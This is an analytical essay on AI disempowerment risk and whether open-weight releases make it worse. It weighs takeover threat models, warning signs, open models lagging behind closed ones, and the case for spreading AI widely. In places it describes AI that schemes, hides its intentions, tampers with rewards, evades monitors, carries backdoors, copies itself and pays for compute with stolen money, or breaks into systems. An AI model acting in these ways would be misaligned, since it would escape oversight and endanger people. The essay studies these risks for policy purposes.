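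However, models do best at work that can be checked, such as mathematics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between such work and open-ended tasks. When they asked agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The three researchers are starting an organisation that will repeat such tests, partly to get early warning of AI that can improve itself. They now call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central, with alignment as one defence among many.

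Kapoor and Narayanan still do not rank disempowerment first, but in practice they now disagree less with those who do. They call for urgent measures to prevent loss of control, and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. If they are wrong about the pace of change, though, society may not have time to recover from a failure. Williams, who shares much of their scepticism, says that the possibility of being wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

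### Rule by a few people

Perhaps a small group of humans is more likely to take over than AI is. This would be a good reason to change priorities, because the result could be nearly as bad for everyone else and last nearly as long. Bales thinks elites with autonomous armies and mass surveillance might keep power for a very long time. In the table, power concentration might be almost as severe as disempowerment and more probable.

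It is less clear that the probability is higher. Davidson's estimate doesn't settle this, because it compares the risk of losing power to *aligned* AI with the combined risk of power concentration and misalignment.

Bales points out that AI systems working for very powerful people would start with a great deal of power, so they would need less ability or ambition to take the rest. Preventing people from concentrating power is therefore one way to prevent disempowerment by AI. But a government could also guard against rogue AI by putting a few officials in charge of all AI, which would concentrate power. Anyone who ranks disempowerment first should have to show that their measures wouldn't create a human dictatorship instead.

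### Attention to present harms

In September 2026, after a prominent resignation at Anthropic and the breach of Hugging Face, AI safety dominated the news. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that it had "completely hijacked" public debate. Sinha argues that talk of superintelligence distorts how people understand computer systems, and so misdirects public concern. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is suspicious of technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe, because this belief serves their interests.

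The belief that AI could disempower humanity can be convenient for AI companies and still be true, and some people who hold it are asking for measures that would cost their own companies money. Researchers could also measure whether concern about the future crowds out concern about the present. Franzen reports a poll from that September in which 64% of respondents thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually, and 80% expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. Critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions, and a poll can't show how legislators spend their time. Still, this one gives no sign that people who fear for humanity's survival have stopped worrying about jobs.

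A more practical version of the objection is that preparations made now will aim at the wrong target. A review in Jotwell attributes this argument to Narayanan and Kapoor, and notes that it applies only to the more aggressive safety laws. It doesn't apply to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage, which people can already see. In the table, this objection lowers the share of the risk that the programme removes. It may well be right about detailed rules for machines that nobody has built, but it is much weaker against measures that would be useful in almost any future, such as better security at AI companies or liability for what agents do.

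### Several crises at once

Disempowerment might begin without a takeover. Bales describes a "polycrisis", in which AI causes several moderate harms that make one another worse. Suppose automation leaves many people unemployed while a few become very rich. The unemployed lose faith in the government, and the rich have little reason to help because they can buy their way out of most problems. Widespread disinformation makes it hard for people to agree on what has gone wrong. A series of cyberattacks then uses up the money and attention of the officials who would have dealt with all this, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity.

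Bales thinks a society in this state could slide into an extreme concentration of power, or into a situation where AI systems make the main decisions and nobody can intervene. Such a society would also be much more vulnerable to power-seeking AI, which might succeed where it would otherwise have failed.

If this is right, governments shouldn't wait for a single dramatic threat, and work on unemployment or disinformation may also protect human power. That weakens the case for a separate programme against disempowerment, but also the complaint that concern about disempowerment distracts from present harms. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on how things could go badly. Harms can also offset one another. For example, a dramatic accident might frighten governments into regulating AI carefully, which would reduce other harms.

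### Which dangers give a warning

In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued for putting takeover ahead of misuse. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he claims that the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, and gives 9/11, Covid and the Hugging Face breach as examples. He argues that because advocates have limited influence, they should demand action in advance only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

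Alexander thinks misuse will give warning before it becomes catastrophic. If criminals use AI to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, governments will step in long before the internet collapses. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects the government to panic and ban everything as soon as an AI-assisted attack kills two people. A superintelligent AI, by contrast, would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, and preparing for such an AI could take years of research.

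Alexander admits that bioterrorism might be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for a small attack to come before a terrible one. For AI to go from making attackers twice as effective to making them a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If attacks happened at random, once every two years on average, and effectiveness doubled every four months, the nine doublings would take three years and the chance of no attack would be about 22%. If effectiveness doubled every month, the chance would be 69%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and at four attacks a year the chance in the faster case would fall to 5%. His argument is therefore reliable only if attacks become much more common or AI improves fairly slowly, and if someone notices that AI helped.

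A warning is useful only if governments respond to it well. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public reaction to the recent incidents as fierce, but it may not change how companies behave. Alexander thinks hacking alone would get people's attention, yet a government alarmed by hacking might secure its computers and do nothing about pathogens.

One of Alexander's own examples of a warning came from AI agents that nobody had told to attack, which counts against the claim that AI would give no warning. Kapoor and Narayanan think the recent incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from doing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. If systems improve gradually, people should keep catching clumsy ones before competent ones appear.

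But we hear only about the agents that get caught, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on the Hinton Lectures given in Toronto by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who described how a warning could fail even if everyone saw it. An AI system might set people with conflicting goals against one another, so that ordinary people couldn't tell whether AI was causing the trouble or a government was abusing it. Officials who wanted to shut the system down would then struggle to win support.

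The continuity hypothesis gives good reason to expect some early warnings of misaligned AI, but not to expect that the last one will come in time. The government should therefore compare how much of each benefit in the table it would lose by waiting. If it would lose 1 of the 5 units against misuse and 6 of the 8 against disempowerment, it should start on disempowerment now. Alexander's point that preparation takes years also supports starting now, because research that begins after a warning may finish too late.

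Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit Alexander's division between dangers that give a warning and dangers that hide. It would be visible in statistics on wages and automation, but there might never be a disaster for the public to react to. If Alexander is right about how politics works, this is another reason to act early.

### How opinion divides

The experts who worked on Bengio and colleagues' assessment disagree about how worried to be. Kapoor and Davidson were both in the writing group, along with two of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The assessment lists loss of control alongside misuse and labour-market effects, and recommends no specific policies. According to the assessment, AI progress could plausibly stall, continue or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

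Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out where such disagreements come from. They first published the study in December 2025 and later extended it to cover interviews up to March 2026. They analysed 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently broke each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and their stated and unstated premises, and a third combined the results, yielding 1,943 conclusions. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

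Of the 209 conclusions on existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones, excluding pairs from the same speaker, and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then searched for the root of each disagreement, meaning a conflict that would remain if the speakers settled their other differences.

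| Type of premise | Share expected from what speakers talked about | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The speakers mostly disagreed about what will happen and why. For example, Yann LeCun expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Roman Yampolskiy thought that an existential failure would allow no second chance. Both regarded human extinction as unacceptable. If the wider debate is also mostly about predictions rather than values, research and experience could settle much of it.

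Fridman chose the guests and some contributed several conclusions, so the figures aren't an opinion poll. The study is also more informative about whether catastrophe is likely than about whether it should take priority over other risks. In one of its comparisons on employment, Sam Altman and Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs but disagreed about whether this called for urgent action, partly because of their values. Ranking AI risks probably involves values in the same way. For instance, an experiment can't settle how many future years to count.

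Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has one of the most alarming forecasts. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that it is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions humans make today, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The two forecasts are compatible because he thinks that the risk at full speed is significantly above 10% and that much of it lies further ahead. A steady 10% a year would give a 27% risk over three years, and a 50% risk would require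 about 21% a year.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and conceded that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now. His estimate is one expert's judgement, and it depends heavily on his forecast of about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. The failure of Kapoor and colleagues' research agents is some evidence against that forecast. But his estimate of about 10% is more than double the probability in the table, and it covers one year instead of ten.

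## Does open release make disempowerment more likely?

Tse and colleagues saw no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse, so the argument that it does relies mostly on reasoning about how it could. Some of the proposed mechanisms would make power-seeking AI harder to contain, and others would speed up gradual disempowerment. How much they matter depends partly on the frontier lag, or how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

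### Copies that nobody can recall

Carlsmith thought people might learn from early power-seeking disasters and stop them from growing. Open release makes that harder because nobody can shut down every copy. Each operator has to decide to shut down their own, and some won't.

The irreversibility of open release also supports the last premise of the gradual argument, that people may lose the means to reverse what they have done. A government that wanted to bring back human workers could order a company to withdraw a hosted model, but it couldn't delete the copies of an open model that firms keep on their own machines. But the support is weaker here, because the government could still forbid firms to use those copies, and large employers are easier to inspect than private individuals.

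Tests before release can also miss abilities that users add later. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025) gives the example of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024. By February 2025, users could cheaply fine-tune it on about 1,000 worked examples to reason at length before answering, which nobody could have done when it came out. The commenter expects that once closed models can do AI research alone, users will be able to train older open models to do it too. That may be too strong, since some abilities probably need a better model to start from. But a developer that relies on pre-release tests is making a permanent decision based on what the model can do at the time.

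### More people decide how careful to be

Once a model's weights are public, each operator decides how to limit and monitor it, and some set no limits. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity and establish global dominance. It did no serious damage, but Dickson concludes that if people can do something with AI agents, someone will probably try it.

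Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" and "abliterated" turns up about 7,000 models that users have fine-tuned to remove the safeguards. This number counts uploads rather than dangerous operators, and many people who want an uncensored model presumably have harmless reasons. ChaosGPT was also attempted misuse. The figures matter for disempowerment mainly because they show how many people will run a model without the developer's precautions.

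Operators can also weaken the precautions by accident while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose. Usually the model then stops refusing dangerous requests, which makes misuse easier but gives the model no aims of its own. An experiment that Dickson describes is more relevant to the power-seeking argument. Researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, giving malicious advice, acting deceptively and asserting that AI should enslave humans.

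A firm that trained a model on its own badly written software might have a similar accident. But saying that AI should enslave humans is very different from planning to do it. Customers can sometimes fine-tune hosted models too, but the host can test the altered model and withdraw it. An open model's protections have to be in its weights, and Casper says that the best techniques applied after the main training resist a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to break these protections, so it may do less damage per step, but it can easily run for more steps than that.

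### The weakest link

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that one person can cause a loss of control by unleashing one capable agent without safeguards. If they are right, the risk depends on the least careful operator, and it rises with the number of operators.

Suppose that 1,000 operators run a capable open model and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). With ten operators, it would be about 1%. To get the same 1% with 1,000 operators, each operator's chance of failure would have to be 100 times lower.

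These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, because operators who run the same weights share any flaws in them. At the other extreme, suppose the only risk is a 0.1% chance that the weights contain a hidden flaw that would make every copy fail. The chance of any failure is then 0.1%, but all 1,000 operators would fail together. The truth is probably in between. If half of each operator's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the chance of at least one failure is about 39%.

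People might also contain a serious failure before it disempowers humanity. To see how much this matters, suppose that 1,000 simultaneous failures would disempower humanity half the time, and consider two guesses about how often a single failure would.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Average number of operators that fail | 1 | 1 |
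| Chance of disempowerment, if 1 single failure in 100 leads to it | 1% | 0.05% |
| Chance of disempowerment, if 1 single failure in 10,000 leads to it | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The number of careless operators is the main problem if single failures are hard to contain. If society can contain nearly all single failures, the main problem is a flaw that many copies share, and running a variety of models would help. Copies of a hosted model share flaws too, but the host can repair them all at once.

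Society has contained the failures seen so far, including the Hugging Face breach. Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind a much more capable system that copies itself across scattered data centres, pays for this with stolen money and eventually hacks robots to spread biological weapons. For a system like that, one failure in 100 might be optimistic. The 63% is therefore a good reason to expect accidents if thousands of people run capable agents, but we can infer very little from it about disempowerment until someone estimates how well people could contain an accident.

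### Cheaper replacement of human work

Gradual disempowerment can happen even if nothing fails. It depends partly on how cheap AI is compared with human labour, and open release tends to make AI cheaper because any company with enough computers can host the model and compete on price.

Open models can be much cheaper to use than closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on hacking tasks both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for the closed Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

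Open release also lets more people use a model than its developer has the computers to serve. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model.

Even so, openness probably speeds up replacement less than these prices suggest. If an AI agent can do several hours of skilled work for $15, price isn't what stops employers from using it, and a drop to $6 will change few decisions. The lower price would matter more where wages are low or the volume of work is huge. Employers also need time to reorganise their work, as Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, and companies with closed models are selling the same kind of labour. Open release therefore gives the gradual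 argument some support, mainly because it makes it harder for anyone to slow adoption by raising prices or rationing access.

### How long the lag is

Many researchers who worry about loss of control worry much less about open models. Dickson asked why during a visit to a research centre in August 2024. The most common answer was that danger would appear first in closed models, which are more capable, and that the world could respond in the time it took open models to catch up.

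In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that open AI lags closed AI by about six months and expects the gap to stay that size. If closed AI is aligned and open AI is dangerous, he thinks the closed systems will have six months to warn people and work out a strategy, and that defenders will keep the advantage afterwards.

Recent estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about three to ten months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and the research group Epoch AI compare overall scores that combine many tests. AISI measures hacking ability, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) combines 17 benchmarks, some with published questions and some with private ones.

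| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall score, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall score, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall score, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
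| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The gap between public and private benchmarks suggests that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on questions like the published ones. If so, the shorter estimates make open models look better than they are. But the longer estimates may be too long, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

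It isn't clear whether the lag is growing. On the 17 benchmarks, it was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that it widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. But in hacking, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025. It cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The Decoder reports that in a later test by the British and American governments' institutes, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

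All these figures measure past lags. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. Someone planning a response needs to know how long open models will take to match *today's* best closed model, which nobody can measure yet. The warning time could also be longer than the lag, because a company may see the danger in a model it hasn't released, but outsiders would benefit from the extra months only if the company told them.

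danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, relies on this lead. The piece, which appeared on the forum LessWrong on November 24, argues that the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can contain them. Today's open models aren't intelligent enough for this and can't work on their own for long enough. The models inside leading companies are far ahead, and danielms thinks the gap is probably widening. The piece concludes that governments should stop frontier development and that this doesn't require a ban on open weights.

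danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. Such a company might do well if governments stopped its closed competitors and left open models alone, so readers should know about the connection, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. A more serious difficulty is that the lag exists only while closed models keep improving. If governments stopped frontier development, open models would catch up with the point where it had stopped. The halt would then have to cover them too, or open developers would become the frontier. The piece makes a good case about what to do first, but it doesn't show that governments can leave open models alone for good.

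### Whether anyone would use the warning

Dickson doubts that the lag would help much. He isn't against open models and didn't support regulating them when he wrote, but he thinks the usual reassurance depends on several things going right.

First, the company that sees the danger has to report it. Dickson noted that even Anthropic, which he thought probably made the strongest promises, had committed only to publishing summaries of evaluations for models it had deployed, not for those it was still developing. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion publicly, so we can't tell from that case whether a company would report a failure that nobody outside had noticed.

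People would also have to agree that the evidence was serious, and Dickson found no accepted standard for deciding this. When experiments showed models scheming or tampering with their own rewards, researchers disagreed about whether to worry, and senior policymakers hardly reacted. The Hugging Face breach got far more attention, but in the same month dozens of technology companies urged Washington not to restrict open weights.

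Even if most laboratories stopped publishing weights, one that continued would be enough to supply everyone. In 2025 Dickson named Meta, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba as committed to openness. According to Epoch AI's data, Meta has since offered a leading model, Muse Spark, only through its own service. But Amazon has published the weights of Ergo, now the best American open model. Restrictions in one country may achieve little. In June, for example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5. If only one laboratory released weights, some risks would be lower than if all did, because there would be fewer models and less competition to improve them, but the risk of loss of control may be only slightly lower.

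Any rules would therefore have to be global. If one country allowed open models, companies elsewhere could set up subsidiaries there, and an AI system that escaped in that country could harm people everywhere. The rules would also have to come quickly. Epoch AI had estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about a year, which Dickson thought was unrealistically short for an international agreement. Most of the newer estimates are under eight months.

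A ban would also be hard to enforce. In 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of a Llama model, and within a week somebody had posted them on 4chan. Governments have fought film piracy for decades without stopping it. Dickson thinks a ban that kept open models from nearly everyone would require severe penalties and extreme surveillance, which he doesn't want.

Dickson is probably right about a complete ban, but the people who rely on the lag may not need one. Governments could use the time to strengthen hospitals and power companies, stop the next model from being released, or act on the chips and data centres that large models need. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. Dickson's objections show that the lag is only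 an opportunity to respond, and that nobody has a plan for using it.

### Limited computing power

People who download a model can't do much to improve it, which is another reason to worry less about open release. In 2016, when OpenAI planned to publish its work, Alexander feared that anyone with the code could run their own frontier laboratory. He worries less now because training takes so much computing power that people can use an open model but not advance beyond it. danielms similarly argues that smaller laboratories lack the computing power for the research and training that self-improvement requires.

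This is a good argument about hobbyists. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate self-improvement with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, and almost nobody who downloads a model could run that. Limited computing power also protects better against disempowerment than against misuse. As another commenter on Dickson's post points out, a terrorist who wants instructions for a weapon needs very little computing power, while a system trying to outcompete the rest of the world would need a great deal. The system might steal money to rent machines, but people would have a chance to notice.

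The argument is weaker for companies that develop open models, because catching up takes much less computing power than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 trillion trillion calculations and that OpenAI used about 66 trillion trillion for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it were several times too high, Moonshot would still have come close with less computing power than OpenAI used. Some companies that publish open weights, such as Amazon, also have plenty of computing power. If a company of that size decided to publish frontier models, a lack of computing power would no longer explain why open models lag.

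Limits on computing power make it unlikely that a lone user will start a runaway cycle of self-improvement with today's open models. These limits don't prevent anyone from running a dangerous agent, and they only delay more capable open models.

### If closed developers can't align their models either

Alexander also points out that nobody knows how to align AI yet, so hobbyists using open models can't undermine a solution that the big companies already have. The more dangerous the closed models are, the less open release adds to the total risk. Suppose that five closed companies each have a 10% chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure is then 41%, and the 1,000 open operators from the earlier example would raise it to 78%. If each company's chance were 50%, the open operators would raise the total only from 97% to 99%. Someone who thinks closed developers are very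 likely to lose control should therefore worry less about the risk that openness adds.

But a company might still prevent a misaligned model from causing harm by monitoring it and limiting what it can reach, which is the approach Kapoor and Narayanan favour. Those controls are part of the company's systems, so if another developer published the weights of an equally capable and equally misaligned model, people would run it without them. Alexander's point is weakest when nobody can align AI but careful operators can control it.

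Closed models might then have to defend everyone else. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (Dickson, 2026) quotes an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo suggested that a minor laboratory might release a dangerous open model in 2028, but that by then an "army of superintelligences" would probably discover any terrorists using it. He added that he wasn't confident. A researcher who replied to Dickson made a more modest argument. He or she thinks the world is better off if the more powerful developers control their models, even if others don't, because the controlled systems can fight off the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources.

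Dickson replies that this defence would amount to worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which no country could set up alone. He also thinks the order of events may be wrong, since AI could already help somewhat with biological weapons in February 2026, when no such army existed.

Even without that surveillance, a lead of several months would help defenders only if they could act in time on what they learned. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that they could do so against an engineered virus, which could spread faster than anyone could develop a cure, or in the software that runs power and water systems, which sometimes goes unpatched for years or even decades. Alexander's confidence in the defenders is more reasonable for frequently updated software, such as web browsers.

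## Does spreading AI widely protect human power?

Open release might also make disempowerment less likely, because it puts strong AI in more people's hands. Its advocates make several claims, any of which could be true without the others. They argue that if enough people have strong AI, no small group can monopolise it. They also argue that outsiders can find faults the developer missed, that many AI systems can check one another, and that people who own their AI don't depend on a company for access.

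### Keeping strong AI from a clique

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and if enough of them refused, the coup failed. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would use AI systems in place of these people. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, point out that AI could let a government watch and control a population without enlisting millions of citizens. Such a regime might also last longer, because dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died, and AI systems could keep the same policies going after that.

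They think an attempt to make AI safer could lead to the same result. A government afraid of terrorists might restrict AI to a trusted minority and put everyone else under surveillance, and that minority could then entrench itself. Even a well-meaning minority might make its own moral mistakes permanent. If people had trained powerful AI systems in the 1960s, many would have seen nothing wrong with teaching them views that we now find abhorrent.

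Spreading AI widely directly addresses this danger. Plotters benefit most from AI if nobody else has anything comparable, so it would help if courts, legislators and journalists had capable models too. A hosted service could supply these, but a company that joined the plot, or gave in to it, could cut off the plotters' opponents on the day of the coup. Nobody could cut off opponents who had already downloaded the weights. Open release can't be reversed, which is dangerous if a model is misaligned but an advantage in this case. This is probably the best argument that open weights in particular protect people's power.

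Spreading AI widely gives only partial protection against a coup. A coup might take only days, so a group with the newest closed model could seize power while open models were still months behind. A developer might also train a model to serve the developer secretly while appearing to serve its users. If that model had open weights and became popular, the developer's opponents might install it themselves. People outside the government can also plot a coup, and an open model that is good at hacking would let a small group black out a capital with fewer experts than it would need today.

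On balance, spreading AI widely should still make concentration of power less likely, because the people best placed to seize power already have money, officials or soldiers, and would gain most from having the best AI to themselves. It would also close off one route to human disempowerment, in which rulers who have replaced all their human helpers with AI lose control of it. It does much less to reduce the risk from AI systems that nobody is using to seize power.

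Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside want developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before they release it, and would like a democratically accountable body to control the most dangerous systems. The entrepreneur Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to leaving such decisions to AI companies, which can come to see themselves as governing the technology they build. Konwinski grants that many of their leaders are thoughtful, but says that "good intentions are not a governance system". This objection is a good reason to take the decision away from the companies, but it doesn't show that publishing the weights is better than letting a public body decide.

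### Faults that outsiders can find

In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan complains that developers of closed models design and grade their own safety tests, then publish the results. Kostanyan, whose employer Reflection is an AI company that signed the July letter supporting open weights, argues that open weights let outsiders check. Tse and colleagues add that some research into the inner workings of models requires direct access to their parameters, which an ordinary hosted service doesn't provide.

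Releasing a model's weights could make power-seeking AI less likely. Carlsmith's third premise is that a model with dangerous aims may look good enough to deploy, and outsiders have a better chance of finding those aims if they can examine the weights than if they can only ask the model questions.

But investigators sometimes need more than published weights, because an open release usually includes only the finished model. Højmark and colleagues had to compare copies of o3 from different stages of its training, which they could do because OpenAI took part in the study. Other developers could give trusted researchers similar access without publishing anything, though they may choose researchers who are unlikely to be very critical.

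*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that research groups without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. Open release therefore has the real benefit of allowing outside scrutiny, but developers could allow much of that scrutiny in other ways. Scrutiny also does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every model passed inspection.

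### AI systems as checks on one another

Kostanyan compares an economy that depends on a few AI companies to a country that plants a single variety of corn, where one disease can ruin the whole crop. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' use of language models through APIs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) names them as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and warns that a fault in their services could make many companies fail together. Human employees are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

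But open release doesn't automatically create variety, since companies that build on the same open model share its flaws. Tse and colleagues warn that these flaws could include an ability to fool the systems that monitor the model. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, explains that people might not notice a shared flaw because similar AI agents that make the same mistake all reach the same confident conclusion, which looks like agreement.

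Suppose five AI systems review a dangerous plan and each has a 10% chance of missing the danger. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. If half of each system's mistakes come from a flaw all five share, they will all miss it about 5% of the time, which is 5,000 times as often. Adding more reviewers with the same flaw would barely lower that rate.

Even if the AI systems had no flaws in common, they might not protect people. Systems with different aims could resist a takeover by any one of them, but still keep that balance in ways that harm people. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept one another from dominating eastern Europe partly by dividing all of Poland among themselves. Weak countries have sometimes survived between strong ones, but often because their survival suited their neighbours.

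Spreading AI widely makes it harder for a single system to rule the world, but Carlsmith's argument does not require a single ruler. A balance among AI systems would keep humans in power only if some of the stronger systems reliably worked for humans, so people would still have to solve much of the alignment problem.

### Competition with nobody in charge

The production web is a scenario with many powerful AI systems and no ruler, in which automated firms gradually stop needing people. Andrew Critch told several versions of it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), where "multipolar" means that power is divided among many parties. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the automated firms. Some countries then relax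 their rules to attract these firms, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind.

All the versions end with the firms using up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines don't. Before that, board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts can't help, because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers and the firms' products are very cheap. By the time people want to shut the firms down, they would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

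Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Similarly, if one firm refused to automate, its competitors would keep automating. Dividing AI among more firms wouldn't stop this process, and might speed it up by adding competitors.

Critch's story may illustrate the danger of misalignment more than the danger of competition. His firms destroy their shareholders' drinking water because training gave them aims that nobody fully understands. A firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, and it is hard to see why it would do the same. But a loyal firm can still do harm if its shareholders get all the profit and bear only a small part of the damage.

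Spreading AI widely does not by itself give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside, or reduce competition to a tolerable level. Critch would try to do both, although he says more work is needed to establish what level of competition is tolerable.

Spreading AI widely may also weaken a safeguard. Davidson expects leaders to make a deal if they see themselves losing power, but a deal is easier to reach among a few dozen people than among millions. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his story of a world in which everyone loses power includes hundreds of companies adapting and selling AI products. His reasoning implies that spreading AI widely makes power concentration less likely but makes it harder to stop a process that disempowers everyone.

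### Owning the model and renting the computer

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that open weights could decide whether people enter the age of strong AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". A company that rents out an AI can raise the price, change the rules or refuse to serve someone, but people who own a downloaded model don't face these risks.

But unlike a yeoman, who owned his land, people who download a large model usually don't own the computers needed to run it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies for computing power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes how a lead in computing power can grow. Firms with more of it can build better models, which attract more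 customers, whose money pays for more data centres.

Several studies give reasons to doubt that openness alone spreads power. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that computing power, data and expertise create hierarchies even among people who work with open models. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds that the creators of an open model still largely decide which values to train into it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of people who pool their computers to train a model that then stays closed, so that they share the work without gaining any of the power.

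Advocates of open weights can reasonably reply that someone who owns a model but rents the computer can move the model to another host, while a customer of a closed service can't take the model elsewhere. The ability to switch hosts gives customers some bargaining power. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the use of open and closed models in one marketplace shifts with their relative prices and abilities, which suggests that they compete. Small models can also run on a person's own device.

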